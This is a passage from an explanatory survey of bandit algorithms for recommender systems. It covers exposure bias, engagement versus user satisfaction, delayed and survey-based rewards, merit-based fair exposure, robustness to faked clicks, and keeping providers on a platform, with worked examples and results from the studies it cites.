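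Shared features are a likely reason. If a user clicks on several comedies, the estimate for every comedy rises, including one that the user has skipped ten times. More exploration did not solve the problem in the follow-up, *Mitigating Exposure Bias in Online Learning to Rank Recommendation* (Mansoury, Mobasher and van Hoof, 2024), which tested five exploration settings. With one of the higher settings, the uncertainty bonus fell steeply after about 1,000 rounds and reached zero at about round 10,000 of 50,000. Exposure became more equal only while the algorithm was still exploring, and the higher settings reduced clicks without making the final result fairer.

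These algorithms infer from the click which items the user saw. On some pages, such as those where users swipe through a row of items, the platform can observe this directly. *Ranking Bandits for Carousel Interfaces with Observable Browsing Depth* (2026) studies a bandit that records how far each user browsed and counts every click on the list, so it can distinguish a skipped item from an unseen one even when the user clicks nothing or clicks several items. The model assumes that how far people browse does not depend on what the system shows them.

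### More credit for clicks further down

The exposure-aware reward model of 2022 keeps the cascading bandit and changes how much each response counts. The reasoning is that a user who clicks far down the list has made an effort to get there and probably wants the item, whereas a skip at the top means that the system misjudged its best guess. For an item at rank *k*, the credit is

- log₂(1 + k) if the user clicked it,
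- −γ / log₂(1 + k) if the user saw it and skipped it,
- nothing if it was below the click.

The number γ sets the strength of the penalty. It has to be small because skips far outnumber clicks, and the 2022 tests used 0.00005.

To see one update, suppose that each album has its own feature, so that the algorithm learns about each one separately. An album's estimated appeal is then its total credit divided by one more than the number of times users have looked at it. Four albums have each had nine looks and a total credit of 2, so all four estimates are 2/10 = 0.20. The next user reads the list and clicks the album in third place:

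| Place | Response | Ordinary credit | New estimate | Exposure-aware credit | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seen, skipped | 0 | 0.182 | −0.00005 | 0.182 |
| 2 | Seen, skipped | 0 | 0.182 | −0.00003 | 0.182 |
| 3 | Clicked | 1 | 0.273 | 2 | 0.364 |
| 4 | Not seen | none | 0.200 | none | 0.200 |

The skipped albums fall by the same amount under both rules, because the ordinary rule already counts the extra look. The new penalty is too small to matter, since it would take 20,000 skips in the top position to cancel one click there. The whole effect comes from the larger credit for clicks lower in the list.

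That credit is the same weight that inverse propensity weighting gives a click under the logarithmic curve. Inverse propensity weighting uses it to make up for impressions that nobody saw, but a cascading bandit has already left those impressions out, so the extra weight pushes the estimate above the item's true appeal. An album with relevance 0.2 in third place earns 0.4 per look on average and overtakes an album with relevance 0.3 in first place, which earns 0.3. Once on top, it earns only 0.2 per look and sinks again. This swapping doesn't reduce clicks while the same albums stay on the list, because the chance of a click does not depend on their order. Clicks fall if an inflated estimate keeps a weak album on the list.

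Mansoury and colleagues tested the 2022 model with data from MovieLens and Amazon's book ratings. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when all items get the same exposure and close to 1 when a few items get nearly all of it. Exposure here includes a logarithmic weight for position. The table gives the clicks in 50,000 rounds and the Gini index, before and after the change:

| Algorithm and data | Clicks | Gini index |
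|---|---|---|
| Topic-based, Amazon | 11,255 → 11,837 | 0.955 → 0.955 |
| Preference-based, Amazon | 16,283 → 16,455 | 0.713 → 0.683 |
| Combined, Amazon | 10,238 → 10,739 | 0.955 → 0.885 |
| Topic-based, MovieLens | 33,642 → 32,341 | 0.988 → 0.983 |
| Preference-based, MovieLens | 15,706 → 15,970 | 0.731 → 0.695 |
| Combined, MovieLens | 31,491 → 30,345 | 0.972 → 0.973 |

Clicks rose in four cases and fell by nearly 4% in two. Exposure became a little more equal in most cases but stayed very unequal in all of them.

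The 2024 version applies the idea to the preference-based algorithm, with three choices of weight: the logarithm, 0.9 to the power *k* − 1, and 0.05 × *k*. It was tested against two other remedies. One shuffles items near the top of the list, and the other gives exposure in proportion to merit. These are the results for lists of ten, where the equality score is one minus the Gini index, so a higher number is fairer:

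| Method | MovieLens clicks | MovieLens equality | Yahoo Music clicks | Yahoo Music equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 0.372 | 0.366 | 0.315 | 0.404 |
| Shuffling | 0.372 | 0.385 | 0.316 | 0.447 |
| Exposure by merit | 0.357 | 0.416 | 0.309 | 0.460 |
| Logarithmic weight | 0.361 | 0.514 | 0.307 | 0.517 |
| Exponential weight | 0.372 | 0.434 | 0.317 | 0.553 |
| Linear weight | 0.359 | 0.506 | 0.301 | 0.531 |

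The logarithmic weight made exposure much more equal and lost about 3% of the clicks. The gains in equality were smaller when Mansoury and colleagues divided each item's exposure by its merit, which they defined as its average relevance to all users. Measured this way, equality on MovieLens rose only from 0.051 to 0.065.

Some of the improvement probably comes from reordering alone. With lists of five on MovieLens, the exponential weight raised the equality score that includes position from 0.308 to 0.472, but changed neither the clicks nor the equality score that ignores position. This is what would happen if the algorithm showed the same films as often as before but in a different order.

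The exponential weight is also puzzling because it falls down the list. A click in fifth place counts 0.66 and a click in first place counts 1. This is the reverse of the stated reasoning, yet exposure became more equal. The 2024 formula also multiplies the penalty by the same weight as the credit. If the weight rises down the list, skips at the bottom are penalized more than skips at the top, so no single weight can both give more credit for clicks at the bottom and penalize skips there less, as the researchers wanted. The 2022 formula avoids this by dividing the penalty by the weight. The problem does not affect the results in the table, for which the researchers set γ to zero. When they raised γ to 0.2, clicks fell almost to zero.

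The 2024 paper also proves a limit on regret. Ignoring logarithmic factors, total regret grows no faster than

d × K × √n,

where *d* is the number of features, *K* the length of the list and *n* the number of rounds. Four times as many rounds can at most double the limit, so the average loss per round shrinks. The ordinary linear cascading bandit has the same limit. With ten features, lists of ten and 50,000 rounds, the expression is already above 22,000 clicks, so the guarantee matters only over much longer periods.

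The proof also requires γ to be no more than 1/weight − 1 at every rank. The logarithmic weight is 1.58 at the second rank, which makes that limit negative, so no value of γ meets the condition, not even zero. The linear weight meets it easily. The proof also measures regret in weighted credit, while the experiments measure it in clicks.

All of these tests are offline. The researchers split each user's past ratings in half, gave one half to the algorithm and used the other half to simulate clicks. The simulated users followed the cascade model exactly, as the algorithm assumes, so the tests could not check whether a click far down the list means the user wants the item more. Ursu's hotel data suggest it doesn't, since people who clicked on a hotel low on the list booked it no more often than people who clicked on one near the top.

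### Mild liking and great liking

Even an accurate count of clicks doesn't measure how much each user gained. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) built a model to show how much this can matter. On each visit, the platform shows a user two items, and the user picks one or leaves. A popular item is worth 1 to everyone. A niche item is worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few enthusiasts, averaging 0 across all users. If one user in 1,000 is an enthusiast, it is worth 999 to that person. Leaving is worth 0, and a random amount averaging zero is added to every option on each visit.

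For items worth v₁ and v₂, let S = e^v₁ + e^v₂. The chance that the user picks something is S/(1 + S), and the user's expected gain is ln(1 + S):

| List | Chance of a pick | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two popular items | 84.5% | 1.86 |
| One popular and one niche, ordinary user | 75.5% | 1.41 |
| One popular and one niche, enthusiast | 100% | 999 |

Finding an enthusiast raises engagement by 15.5 percentage points and utility more than five-hundredfold, but a system that learns from picks measures only the first gain. Over 100 visits, that gain adds 15.5 picks for the one user in 1,000 who is an enthusiast, or about 0.016 per user on average. Showing an ordinary user a niche item just once loses 0.09 picks. A system that maximises engagement will therefore never show niche items, and so never identify the enthusiasts. Besbes and colleagues prove that this policy maximises engagement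 whenever enthusiasts are rare enough.

Their alternative starts every user on one popular and one niche item. After each choice, it updates the probability that the user is an enthusiast, and it switches to two popular items once that probability falls below its starting value. Ordinary users pick the niche item only 9% of the time, so the policy switches 91% of them after one visit. When enthusiasts are very rare and later visits are discounted so that a user's future is worth about 100 visits, this policy loses 0.12% of engagement and raises utility by 53.4%. A platform that cares only about the current visit would lose 10.6% of engagement for a 29.3% gain in utility.

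The size of the gain depends on the assumption that a niche item's average worth stays at 0, which means enthusiasts must value it more the rarer they are. If it were instead worth 10 to one user in 1,000, finding that user would raise average utility by less than half a percent. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which the platform did not know what the items were worth and tastes for niche items varied more smoothly. Engagement and utility diverged only when few people liked niche items, and in that case a short period of mixed lists again gave a large gain in utility for a small loss of engagement.

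### Reacting to a post and wanting to see it

In that model people always pick what is best for them, and the only problem with clicks is that they don't show how much people gain. On social media, people may also respond to posts they would rather not see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of posts for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the posts in random order, without knowing which set each came from. They rated each post and said whether they wanted to see posts like it.

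Twitter users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the most recent posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. A bandit that learned from time spent would therefore have favored that ranking, although people wanted its political posts less.

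The researchers also reordered each person's posts, about 20 in all, by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. These lists contained less anger and partisanship, mostly because they had fewer posts from the other side. They also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. A reward based on what people say they want can thus create a different problem by showing them less from the other side. The evidence covers one moment, a small pool of posts for each person, and a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

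The type of engagement matters as well. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label posts and compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with those expressed in their feeds in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (average rank correlation 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to go against them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found a slight match for Republicans.

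Likes and reposts matched people's values, but replies matched them much less, and for Democrats the relationship was slightly negative. People often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded responses, but X's published code from 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose 3% of readers would reply to a provocative post and 2% would like it, while 0.5% would reply to a pleasant one and 15% would like it. With weights of 27 and 1, the provocative post scores 0.83 and the pleasant one 0.29. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this could create a loop in which people who argue with posts are shown more of them. However, they had response records from only 149 participants and did not test the cause directly.

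### Learning from surveys and later behaviour

The obvious remedy is to ask users. Meta, for example, asks randomly chosen viewers of Facebook Reels, its short videos, "How well does this video match your interests?" and has them answer on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that is trained to predict the answers and used in ranking, and reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction. A bandit could use the same predicted answer as its reward, though Meta's system is not a bandit.

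Since few people answer surveys, a bandit has to choose when to ask. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, study a bandit that gets a free early signal after each choice, such as whether the user watched for more than seven seconds. It then decides whether to spend part of a limited budget on measuring the outcome that matters. Their algorithm is more likely to measure when two conditions hold:

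1. The candidate policies disagree about what to show this user, so the answer will help to choose between them.
2. The early signal leaves much doubt about the outcome. If a user leaves a video after one second, a survey would add little.

Measuring only some outcomes could bias what the bandit learns, so the algorithm corrects its predictions. Suppose it predicts a satisfaction of 0.6 from the early signal, the true value is 0.4, and it measures one case in ten. It uses 0.6 in the nine unmeasured cases and 0.6 + (0.4 − 0.6)/0.1 = −1.4 in the measured one. The average is (9 × 0.6 − 1.4)/10 = 0.4, which matches the true value.

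A small budget still slows learning. Lee and Kosorok prove a limit on the regret that includes the factor 1 + √(T/B), where *T* is the number of rounds and *B* the number of measurements. The factor is 2 when the bandit measures every outcome and 11 when it measures one in a hundred. They tested the method on logs from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. Using the early signal to decide what to measure helped most when the budget covered 4 to 8% of rounds. With a smaller budget, the bandit used nearly all its measurements to get started, and with a larger one it had plenty of data without the signal's help. The target outcome was the share of the video that users watched, which is still a measure of engagement.

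Other designs change what feedback the system collects, or when. *Recycling History* (Sankagiri, Etesami and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking users to compare an item they have just finished with one they consumed earlier. The comparison adds no regret because the system does not have to show the earlier item again. *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (2025) describes a bandit that collects human feedback only when it is uncertain what to choose.

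Value can also appear late. Suppose half of the people who discover a six-part crime podcast return the next day, but they finish it within a week, having listened on four days. Only a tenth of those who discover a weekly interview show return the next day, but they listen on eight days over two months. A bandit that learns from next-day returns will promote the crime series. A bandit that waits two months for the full count will learn which show people listen to on more days, but too late to guide its recommendations while a show is new.

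*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes Spotify's way around this. The reward is the number of days on which a listener plays a show in the 60 days after discovering it. The method first learns from older shows how early listening predicts later listening. For a new show, it updates its estimate of the 60-day total and the estimate's uncertainty each day. Like LinkedIn's marketing system, the bandit then draws a random plausible value for each show and recommends the show with the highest draw.

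In simulations with real listening records for 200 podcasts, the bandit that learned from next-day returns kept making bad choices throughout the test. The bandit that waited for complete results did about as badly for the first 60 days. The new method came close to a hypothetical bandit that sees the full 60-day results immediately. Without data from older shows, the new method did no better than the bandit that waited.

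Spotify then tested the method for two months on hundreds of millions of users and adopted it for podcast recommendations. The live version ranked shows by their estimated totals and did no deliberate exploration, so the test supports the prediction method more than the bandit. The reward is also still based on listening, though over a longer period. It reflects whether people drop a show, but not whether they regret the habit or are glad of it.

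An early signal can be useful for training a bandit even if its average is the same for every message. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) examines push notifications, where the outcome arrives too late to train the bandit. A platform might compare a candidate signal's average across messages and reject the signal if the averages are equal. Suppose one message makes commuters 5 percentage points more likely to open the app and everyone else 5 points less likely, and another message does the opposite. If the two groups are the same size, the averages are identical, but a bandit that knows who commutes could raise everyone's chance of opening the app by 5 points.

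A better reward does not by itself spread exposure. *A Bandit-Based Approach to Educational Recommender Systems* (2026) uses learners' gain in skill as the reward for choosing exercises. In its tests on held-out data, the algorithm with the highest reward also concentrated its choices on the narrowest set of exercises. This harms nobody, because exercises have no income to lose. If the arms were tutors competing for pupils, the same reward would leave most of them with few pupils or none.

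## How can a bandit divide exposure by merit or by need?

A bandit that learns from clicks ends up showing mostly one arm, so a designer who wants to spread exposure has to add a rule for how much each arm should get. Some rules divide exposure by merit, so that better arms get more. Others give providers the exposure they need to stay on the platform. Under either kind of rule, the algorithm has to learn how good the arms are while it divides exposure among them.

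### Exposure in proportion to merit

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, apply the merit rule from fair ranking to bandits and call the result *FairX*. An arm's merit is f(μ), where μ is its mean reward, such as its click rate, and f is a merit function that the designer chooses. The arm's share of the displays is

share of arm a = f(μ of a) / sum of f(μ) over all arms.

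An arm's share is the probability that the system shows it to a given visitor, and the system never ends up always showing the same arm.

Suppose 10% of visitors click on album A and 9% click on album B. If f is the click rate itself, A's share is 0.10/0.19, or 53%. If f is the tenth power of the click rate, A's merit is 2.87 times B's and its share is 74%:

| Merit function | Album A's share | Album B's share | Clicks per million displays |
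|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every album | 50% | 50% | 95,000 |
| The click rate | 53% | 47% | 95,263 |
| The click rate to the tenth power | 74% | 26% | 97,415 |
| None (always show the better album) | 100% | 0% | 100,000 |

A flat merit function gives equal exposure, and an extremely steep one gives an ordinary bandit, so the formula covers every degree of inequality in between. Choosing the merit function f is therefore an ethical decision. Someone who knew both click rates exactly would still have to decide whether an album that is 90% as good deserves 90% as much exposure or 35% as much.

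The form of the function matters as well as its steepness. Wang and colleagues used f(μ) = e^(cμ) in their experiments, so the split of displays between two albums depends on the difference between their click rates. With a power function, it depends on the ratio. With c = 10, an album with a 10% click rate gets 52.5% of the displays when the other album's rate is 9%. If the rates were 1% and 0.9%, the exponential function would split the displays almost evenly. The tenth power would give the better album 74% in both cases.

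Proportional shares lose many clicks when the catalogue contains many weak items. Suppose one album has a click rate of 10% and 99 others have 5%. If f is the click rate, the best album gets only 2% of the displays, and the system gets about 51,000 clicks per million displays, compared with 100,000 if it always showed the best album. If f is the click rate raised to the tenth power, the best album gets 91% of the displays and the system gets about 95,600 clicks.

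FairX also has a contextual version, which uses each visitor's predicted click rates to calculate separate shares for that visitor. An album that is every visitor's close second choice then gets nearly half of all displays.

### Two kinds of regret

Ordinary regret compares an algorithm with always showing the best arm, which FairX forbids. Wang and colleagues therefore measure two other quantities. *Reward regret* is the reward that the fair policy would have earned minus the reward that the algorithm's choices were expected to earn. *Fairness regret* adds up how far the algorithm's shares were from the fair ones:

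fairness regret = sum over all rounds of Σ |fair share − actual share|.

Suppose f is the click rate, so the fair shares for the two albums are 53% and 47%. A system that shows only A has a fairness regret of 0.95 per round, or about 947,000 over a million rounds. Over the same million rounds, its reward regret is −4,737 clicks because it gets more clicks than the fair policy, so a low reward regret can be a sign of unfairness.

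The measure also compares probabilities in each round, so errors do not cancel out over time. A system that alternates strictly between two equally good albums gives each exactly half of the displays. But in every round one album has a probability of 1 and the other 0, so the fairness regret rises by 1. Under Equity of Attention, which adds up each item's exposure over many rankings, this system would be fair.

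### Learning the shares

Wang and colleagues adapt two standard bandit algorithms. One is based on *upper confidence bounds* (UCB), which means acting on the most favourable values that the data allow. It repeats these steps for each visitor:

1. It calculates each arm's average reward so far and a margin of uncertainty, which is a constant divided by the square root of the number of times it has shown the arm.
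2. From all the combinations of click rates within these margins, it picks the one under which a fair policy would earn the most.
3. It works out the shares as if those click rates were the true ones.
4. It draws an arm at random from the shares, shows it and records the response.

Suppose album A got 40 clicks in 400 displays and album B got 9 in 100. With a constant of 0.5, the margins are 2.5 percentage points for A and 5 for B. The most favourable click rates within those margins are 12.5% for A and 14% for B, so B gets 53% of the next displays despite its lower observed click rate. This adds data on B, which has been displayed less.

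The second step can also work against an uncertain arm. Suppose A's click rate is known to be 10%, but a third album's is known only to be between 1% and 3%. A fair policy earns more if the true figure is 1%, because the weak album then gets 9% of the displays instead of 23%. The algorithm therefore uses 1%. This may be one reason the UCB version was less fair than its rival in the experiments, which accounted for part of its higher reward. The second step is also hard to compute exactly, so the researchers used an approximation.

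The other FairX algorithm uses *Thompson sampling*, the method of random draws behind Spotify's podcast bandit. It puts the draws into the merit function and picks an arm at random, using the resulting shares as probabilities, rather than showing the arm with the highest draw. If it draws 11% for A and 8% for B, it shows A with probability 0.11/0.19, or 58%. It doesn't need a search, so each round takes much less computation.

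Both algorithms get close to the fair policy over time. With *K* arms and *T* rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they have

reward regret of at most √(K × T), and fairness regret of at most (L/γ) × √(K × T).

Here γ is the lowest merit an arm can have, and *L* is the steepest slope of the merit function. For Thompson sampling, the limits hold on average over the range of click rates the algorithm assumed at the start. Because the limits grow only with the square root of *T*, the average unfairness per round shrinks towards zero.

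The factor L/γ can be very large. Suppose all click rates lie between 5% and 10%, and there are ten arms and a million rounds, so that √(K × T) is about 3,200. If f is the click rate itself, L/γ is 20 and the limit on fairness regret is about 63,000, compared with a worst possible total of 2 million. If f is the click rate raised to the tenth power, L/γ is about 100,000, and the limit is so far above 2 million that it guarantees nothing.

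### Why merit needs a floor and a gentle slope

The factor reflects a real difficulty. Wang and colleagues prove that if the merit function can come too close to zero or be too steep, then for every algorithm there are arms on which its fairness regret is at least 0.015 × T. On those arms, its regret averages at least 0.015 per round, however long it runs.

The floor matters because shares depend on ratios of merit. Suppose f is the click rate and two albums have rates of 0.01% and 0.02%. Their fair shares are 33% and 67%, but the system would need a very large number of displays to learn which album should get which share. Adding a small constant to every album's merit removes this problem by pushing both shares towards 50%.

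A steep merit function causes the same trouble at any click rate. Suppose an album's merit is 9 if its click rate is above 9.95% and 1 if it is below. Albums with click rates of 10% and 9.9% would then deserve 90% and 10% of the displays. Telling them apart takes about 1.4 million displays of each, and until then the system may give 90% of the displays to the wrong album. If merit equals the click rate, the fair shares are 50.3% and 49.7%, and confusing the two albums does almost no harm.

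Wang and colleagues tested the algorithms on a biology dataset of 2,417 examples, each belonging to one or more of 14 classes. Each class was an arm, which earned a reward of 1 if a randomly drawn example belonged to it. After 2 million rounds, ordinary bandits gave almost all exposure to one arm, although another had only slightly lower merit. The FairX algorithms reached the fair shares. A much simpler method, which put each arm's current average reward into the merit function and occasionally chose at random, did surprisingly well. The fair shares already make a system try every arm, so it needs less deliberate exploration.

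They also replayed a log of clicks on Yahoo's news page, for which Yahoo had picked articles at random. Reward regret levelled off quickly. The results for fairness regret were worse, because readers' interest in an article changes over the day while the fair policy in the test assumed fixed click rates. News is a natural use for such a system, so this is a practical limit.

### When merit is uncertain

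FairX gives items unequal shares of exposure even when their merit differs only slightly, and the shares stay unequal however much the system learns. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) argue instead, in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, that the main reason to treat similar items similarly is that nobody knows for certain which is better. If an item has a 60% chance of being among the best *k*, a fair system should place it in the top *k* at least 60% of the time.

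Thompson sampling divides exposure by merit, putting each item in a position as often as the item is likely to belong there. It draws a plausible merit for every item and sorts the items by these draws. Suppose albums A and B have each been displayed 100 times, and A got 10 clicks and B got 9. A has about a 60% chance of being the better album, so it should come first about 60% of the time. If the click rates are still 10% and 9% after 10,000 displays each, A's chance rises to about 99%, and B almost never comes first.

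Under this rule, B's exposure disappears as evidence accumulates, whereas FairX with click rate as merit would keep giving B 47%. Which outcome is fairer depends on whether B deserves exposure because it is nearly as good or because it might be better.

The rule by Singh and colleagues does not account for how much items differ in merit. Suppose one item has a merit of 1 for certain and another has a 1% chance of a merit of 1,000. The risky item is worth ten times as much on average, but under the rule it can be ranked first only 1% of the time. Singh and colleagues respond that if a platform wants to favor such items, its definition of merit should reflect that.

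They also show that a fair rule can give a platform a reason to learn more. Suppose a job site recommends one candidate. It knows that one man has a merit of 1, and that one of ten women has a merit of 1.1 and the rest have none, but it doesn't know which woman is the best. A site that maximises merit recommends the man and loses only 0.1. A fair site has to recommend each woman a tenth of the time, because one of them is certainly the best candidate, so it gets an average merit of 0.11. Identifying the best woman would gain the first site 0.1 and the fair site 0.99.

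### A paper recommender with real users

Singh and colleagues tested their rule at KDD 2020, a data science conference held online. They built a system that recommended the conference's papers to attendees and randomly assigned each user to one of two versions. The control version sorted papers by a relevance score, based mainly on the words a paper shared with the user's own publications. The fair version added random noise to each score before sorting.

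The researchers gave more noise to papers whose highest score was lower. They reasoned that reviewers had accepted every paper, so each must interest somebody. If a paper had low scores for all users, the scores were probably wrong for the users it would interest. The researchers set the standard deviation of each paper's noise so that its highest score plus two standard deviations came to 1.1. A paper whose highest score was 0.9 got a standard deviation of 0.1, and a paper whose highest score was 0.5 got 0.3.

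Users saw their recommendations in pages of five, and the researchers counted a paper as exposed only if the user scrolled to its page. This is closer to real attention than a formula based on rank, though it does not show that the user looked at the paper. The fair version roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure and lowered the Gini index of exposure from 0.330 to 0.300.

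Of the 923 people who signed up, about half never used the system. These are the results for those who did:

| | Control (213 users) | Fair (248 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Pages viewed per user | 10.81 | 10.80 |
| Abstracts read per user | 3.72 | 2.68 |
| Papers added to calendar per user | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| PDFs opened per user | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Bookmarks per user | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The test was too small to establish that fairness did users little harm. Users of the fair version read 28% fewer abstracts and added 41% fewer papers to their calendars. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Singh and colleagues conclude that fairness did not appear to harm users much, but some of this loss may have been real. The benefit to papers is clearer, because the researchers could measure exposure for every paper at the conference. The system was not a bandit, since it did not learn from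 what users clicked.

### Merit within a set

FairX assumes that the system shows one item and sees how users respond to it. But sometimes a platform chooses several at once and sees only the total response. For example, a company might send free samples to ten people on a social network and observe only how many others hear about the product. It then has to work out how much each of the ten contributed.

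*Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (Sharma, Jain and Dhamal, 2026) defines an item's merit with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. A member's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the group's total when members join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. The usual version requires the value of showing the whole catalogue together, which a platform with room for only *K* items can never observe, so the paper's version uses only sets of up to *K* items.

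Suppose a page has room for two of three songs. Alone, songs A and B would each please 40% of listeners and song C 20%. A and B appeal to many of the same people, so together they please only 50%, while A with C or B with C pleases 60%. When A appears with B, it adds 40 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, or 25 on average. With C, it adds 40 either way. A's merit is the average of 25 and 40, or 32.5, and B's is the same. C adds 20 in every case, so its merit is 20. If exposure is proportional to merit, A and B should each appear on 76% of pages and C on 47%. If merit were the share of listeners each song pleases alone, C would appear on only 40%, because it would get no credit for reaching people whom the other songs miss.

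To learn these merits, the algorithm picks a set and shows its first member alone, then the first two together, and so on, crediting each rise in the total to the member just added. It weights these credits to correct for picking some sets more often than others, and it sometimes picks a set completely at random. Because the algorithm sees only totals, it learns more slowly, and fairness regret grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T. The researchers prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret would be 10,000 instead of 1,000.

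In a simulation of how influence spreads through a Facebook network of 534 people, with ten chosen at a time for up to 100 million rounds, the proposed algorithm had the lowest fairness regret of all the methods compared. It chose people almost exactly in proportion to merit. A platform rarely gets that many rounds with a fixed catalogue, and showing partial sets leaves places on the page empty.

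### Faked clicks

A rule that rewards merit gives providers a reason to fake merit. Zhang and Wang (2026) studied this problem in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, using a rule that constrains the order of the arms' chances of being shown, not their proportions. One arm may have a higher chance of being shown to a given kind of user than another only if its true reward for that kind of user is higher. The rule must hold with high probability for every kind of user in every round.

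Their algorithm satisfies the rule by treating arms as equal until there is strong evidence that they differ. Suppose the estimated click rates are 10%, 9%, 8% and 5%, and the current margin is 1.5 points. The algorithm links the 10% arm to the 9% arm and the 9% arm to the 8% arm, so all three form one chain and each gets a third of the displays. It drops the 5% arm. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, which breaks up the chain. In the simpler of their two settings, this caution raises the lowest achievable regret from the order of log T to the order of (log T)².

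Zhang and Wang suppose that someone can alter the rewards the algorithm records, up to a fixed total. A small total, growing only with powers of log T, can make the algorithm permanently unfair. Suppose two sellers are equally good for some shoppers, and one fakes enough early clicks to make its rival look worse. The algorithm stops showing the rival to those shoppers, so it collects no data that could correct the mistake. Because the sellers are equally good, the platform loses no sales and its regret looks normal. If the sellers are not equally good, a similar attack can also cause regret that grows in proportion to T.

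Zhang and Wang protect their algorithm by lengthening the early period of random choice and widening the margin for treating arms as equal. Both adjustments depend on the total amount of faking, so the platform has to know that amount in advance. Their attacker is also stronger than most real attackers, because it knows every arm's true reward and sees each choice before altering the result.

A proportional rule would probably resist this attack better, since it never drops an arm. If a seller fakes 1,000 clicks, its estimated click rate is 10 percentage points too high after 10,000 displays but only 0.1 points too high after a million. A seller who can keep faking clicks would still hold an undeserved share of exposure.

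### Providers who leave

Rules based on merit do not account for how much exposure a provider needs. *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems* (Ben-Porat and Torkan, 2023) models providers, such as bloggers, as arms and divides time into phases, such as months. Each provider needs a threshold number of displays in every phase to cover its costs, and it leaves for good if it gets fewer. This is the harshest form of the threshold curve for provider utility.

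The system in this model aims only to please users. It shows a provider to people who do not want it when this keeps the provider available for people who do. Ben-Porat and Torkan call this *subsidising* an arm.

Suppose a phase has 100 visits. Provider 1 suits one type of user and provider 2 the other, and a visitor who sees the right provider gains 1. Provider 1 needs 10 displays per phase and provider 2 needs 60. The table gives the total gain over *T* visits:

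| Users who want provider 1 / provider 2 | If the system keeps both | If provider 2 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.9T | 0.5T |
| 90% / 10% | 0.5T | 0.9T |

Provider 2 needs 60 displays per phase to stay. When the two user types are equally common, about 50 visitors per phase want it, so the system has to show it to about ten others. This loses about ten matches per phase but keeps the 50. Without the extra displays, provider 2 reaches 60 in fewer than 3% of phases and soon leaves. When only 10% of users want provider 2, keeping it means showing it to 50 people who don't want it to serve ten who do.

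Sometimes a provider needs help only against bad luck. If two providers each need 40 displays per phase and users are split evenly between them, each expects 50. But in about 3.5% of phases, fewer than 40 users of one type arrive by chance. Over 200 phases, the probability that at least one provider leaves is about 99.9%. The system can prevent this by tracking the counts and giving a few extra displays to a provider that is running short.

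### Why the system has to choose whom to keep

A system that never subsidises providers loses about half of the possible gain in the evenly split case. A system that keeps every provider wastes displays on those that nobody wants. If one provider pleases everyone and another pleases no one but needs 20 displays in every 100, the system loses at least 20% of the possible gain for as long as it keeps both. Ben-Porat and Torkan use these cases to prove that either policy can have regret proportional to *T*, where regret is the shortfall against a system that knows users' tastes from the start.

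Their own algorithm works in three steps:

1. For a learning period, it gives every provider enough displays to stay and measures how much each type of user likes each provider.
2. It considers every possible group of providers and estimates how much users would gain per phase if it kept exactly that group.
3. It shows only the best group from then on, subsidising its members where necessary, and lets the others leave.

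The learning period lasts about a constant times T^(2/3) visits. With ten providers who each need at most a tenth of the displays, learning would take about 100,000 of a million visits. Regret also grows with T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, and the researchers prove that no algorithm can do better in general. An ordinary bandit can stop showing an arm and return to it later, but here a provider that leaves does not come back. The system therefore has to keep giving doubtful providers the exposure they need until it is fairly sure which ones it can do without.

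The method requires the providers' thresholds to fit into one phase together. Otherwise, some providers will leave before the system has learned enough about them. With 30 providers, it also has to compare about a billion groups. Ben-Porat and Torkan offer a faster version, but it comes close only to a benchmark of about 63% of the best possible gain.

The system also has to know every threshold in advance. Otherwise, any algorithm can have regret proportional to *T*, because the system discovers a threshold only by missing it, and by then the provider has left. Giving everyone plenty of exposure to be safe would waste displays on providers who need little. Platforms such as YouTube publish the thresholds for their payments, but the point at which a creator gives up is private. Ben-Porat and Torkan suggest that providers could report their thresholds, though a provider would gain by exaggerating.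 They also suggest a model in which the chance of leaving rises gradually as exposure falls, which seems more realistic for people who post for several reasons besides money.

### Quotas, merit and survival

A simpler way to protect providers is a fixed quota that guarantees every arm a minimum number of pulls. Ben-Porat and Torkan contrast their model with earlier bandits of this kind, in which a regulator sets the minimum for fairness and the system must meet it for every arm. In their model, the minimum comes from the provider's costs, and the system meets it only if users gain from keeping the provider.

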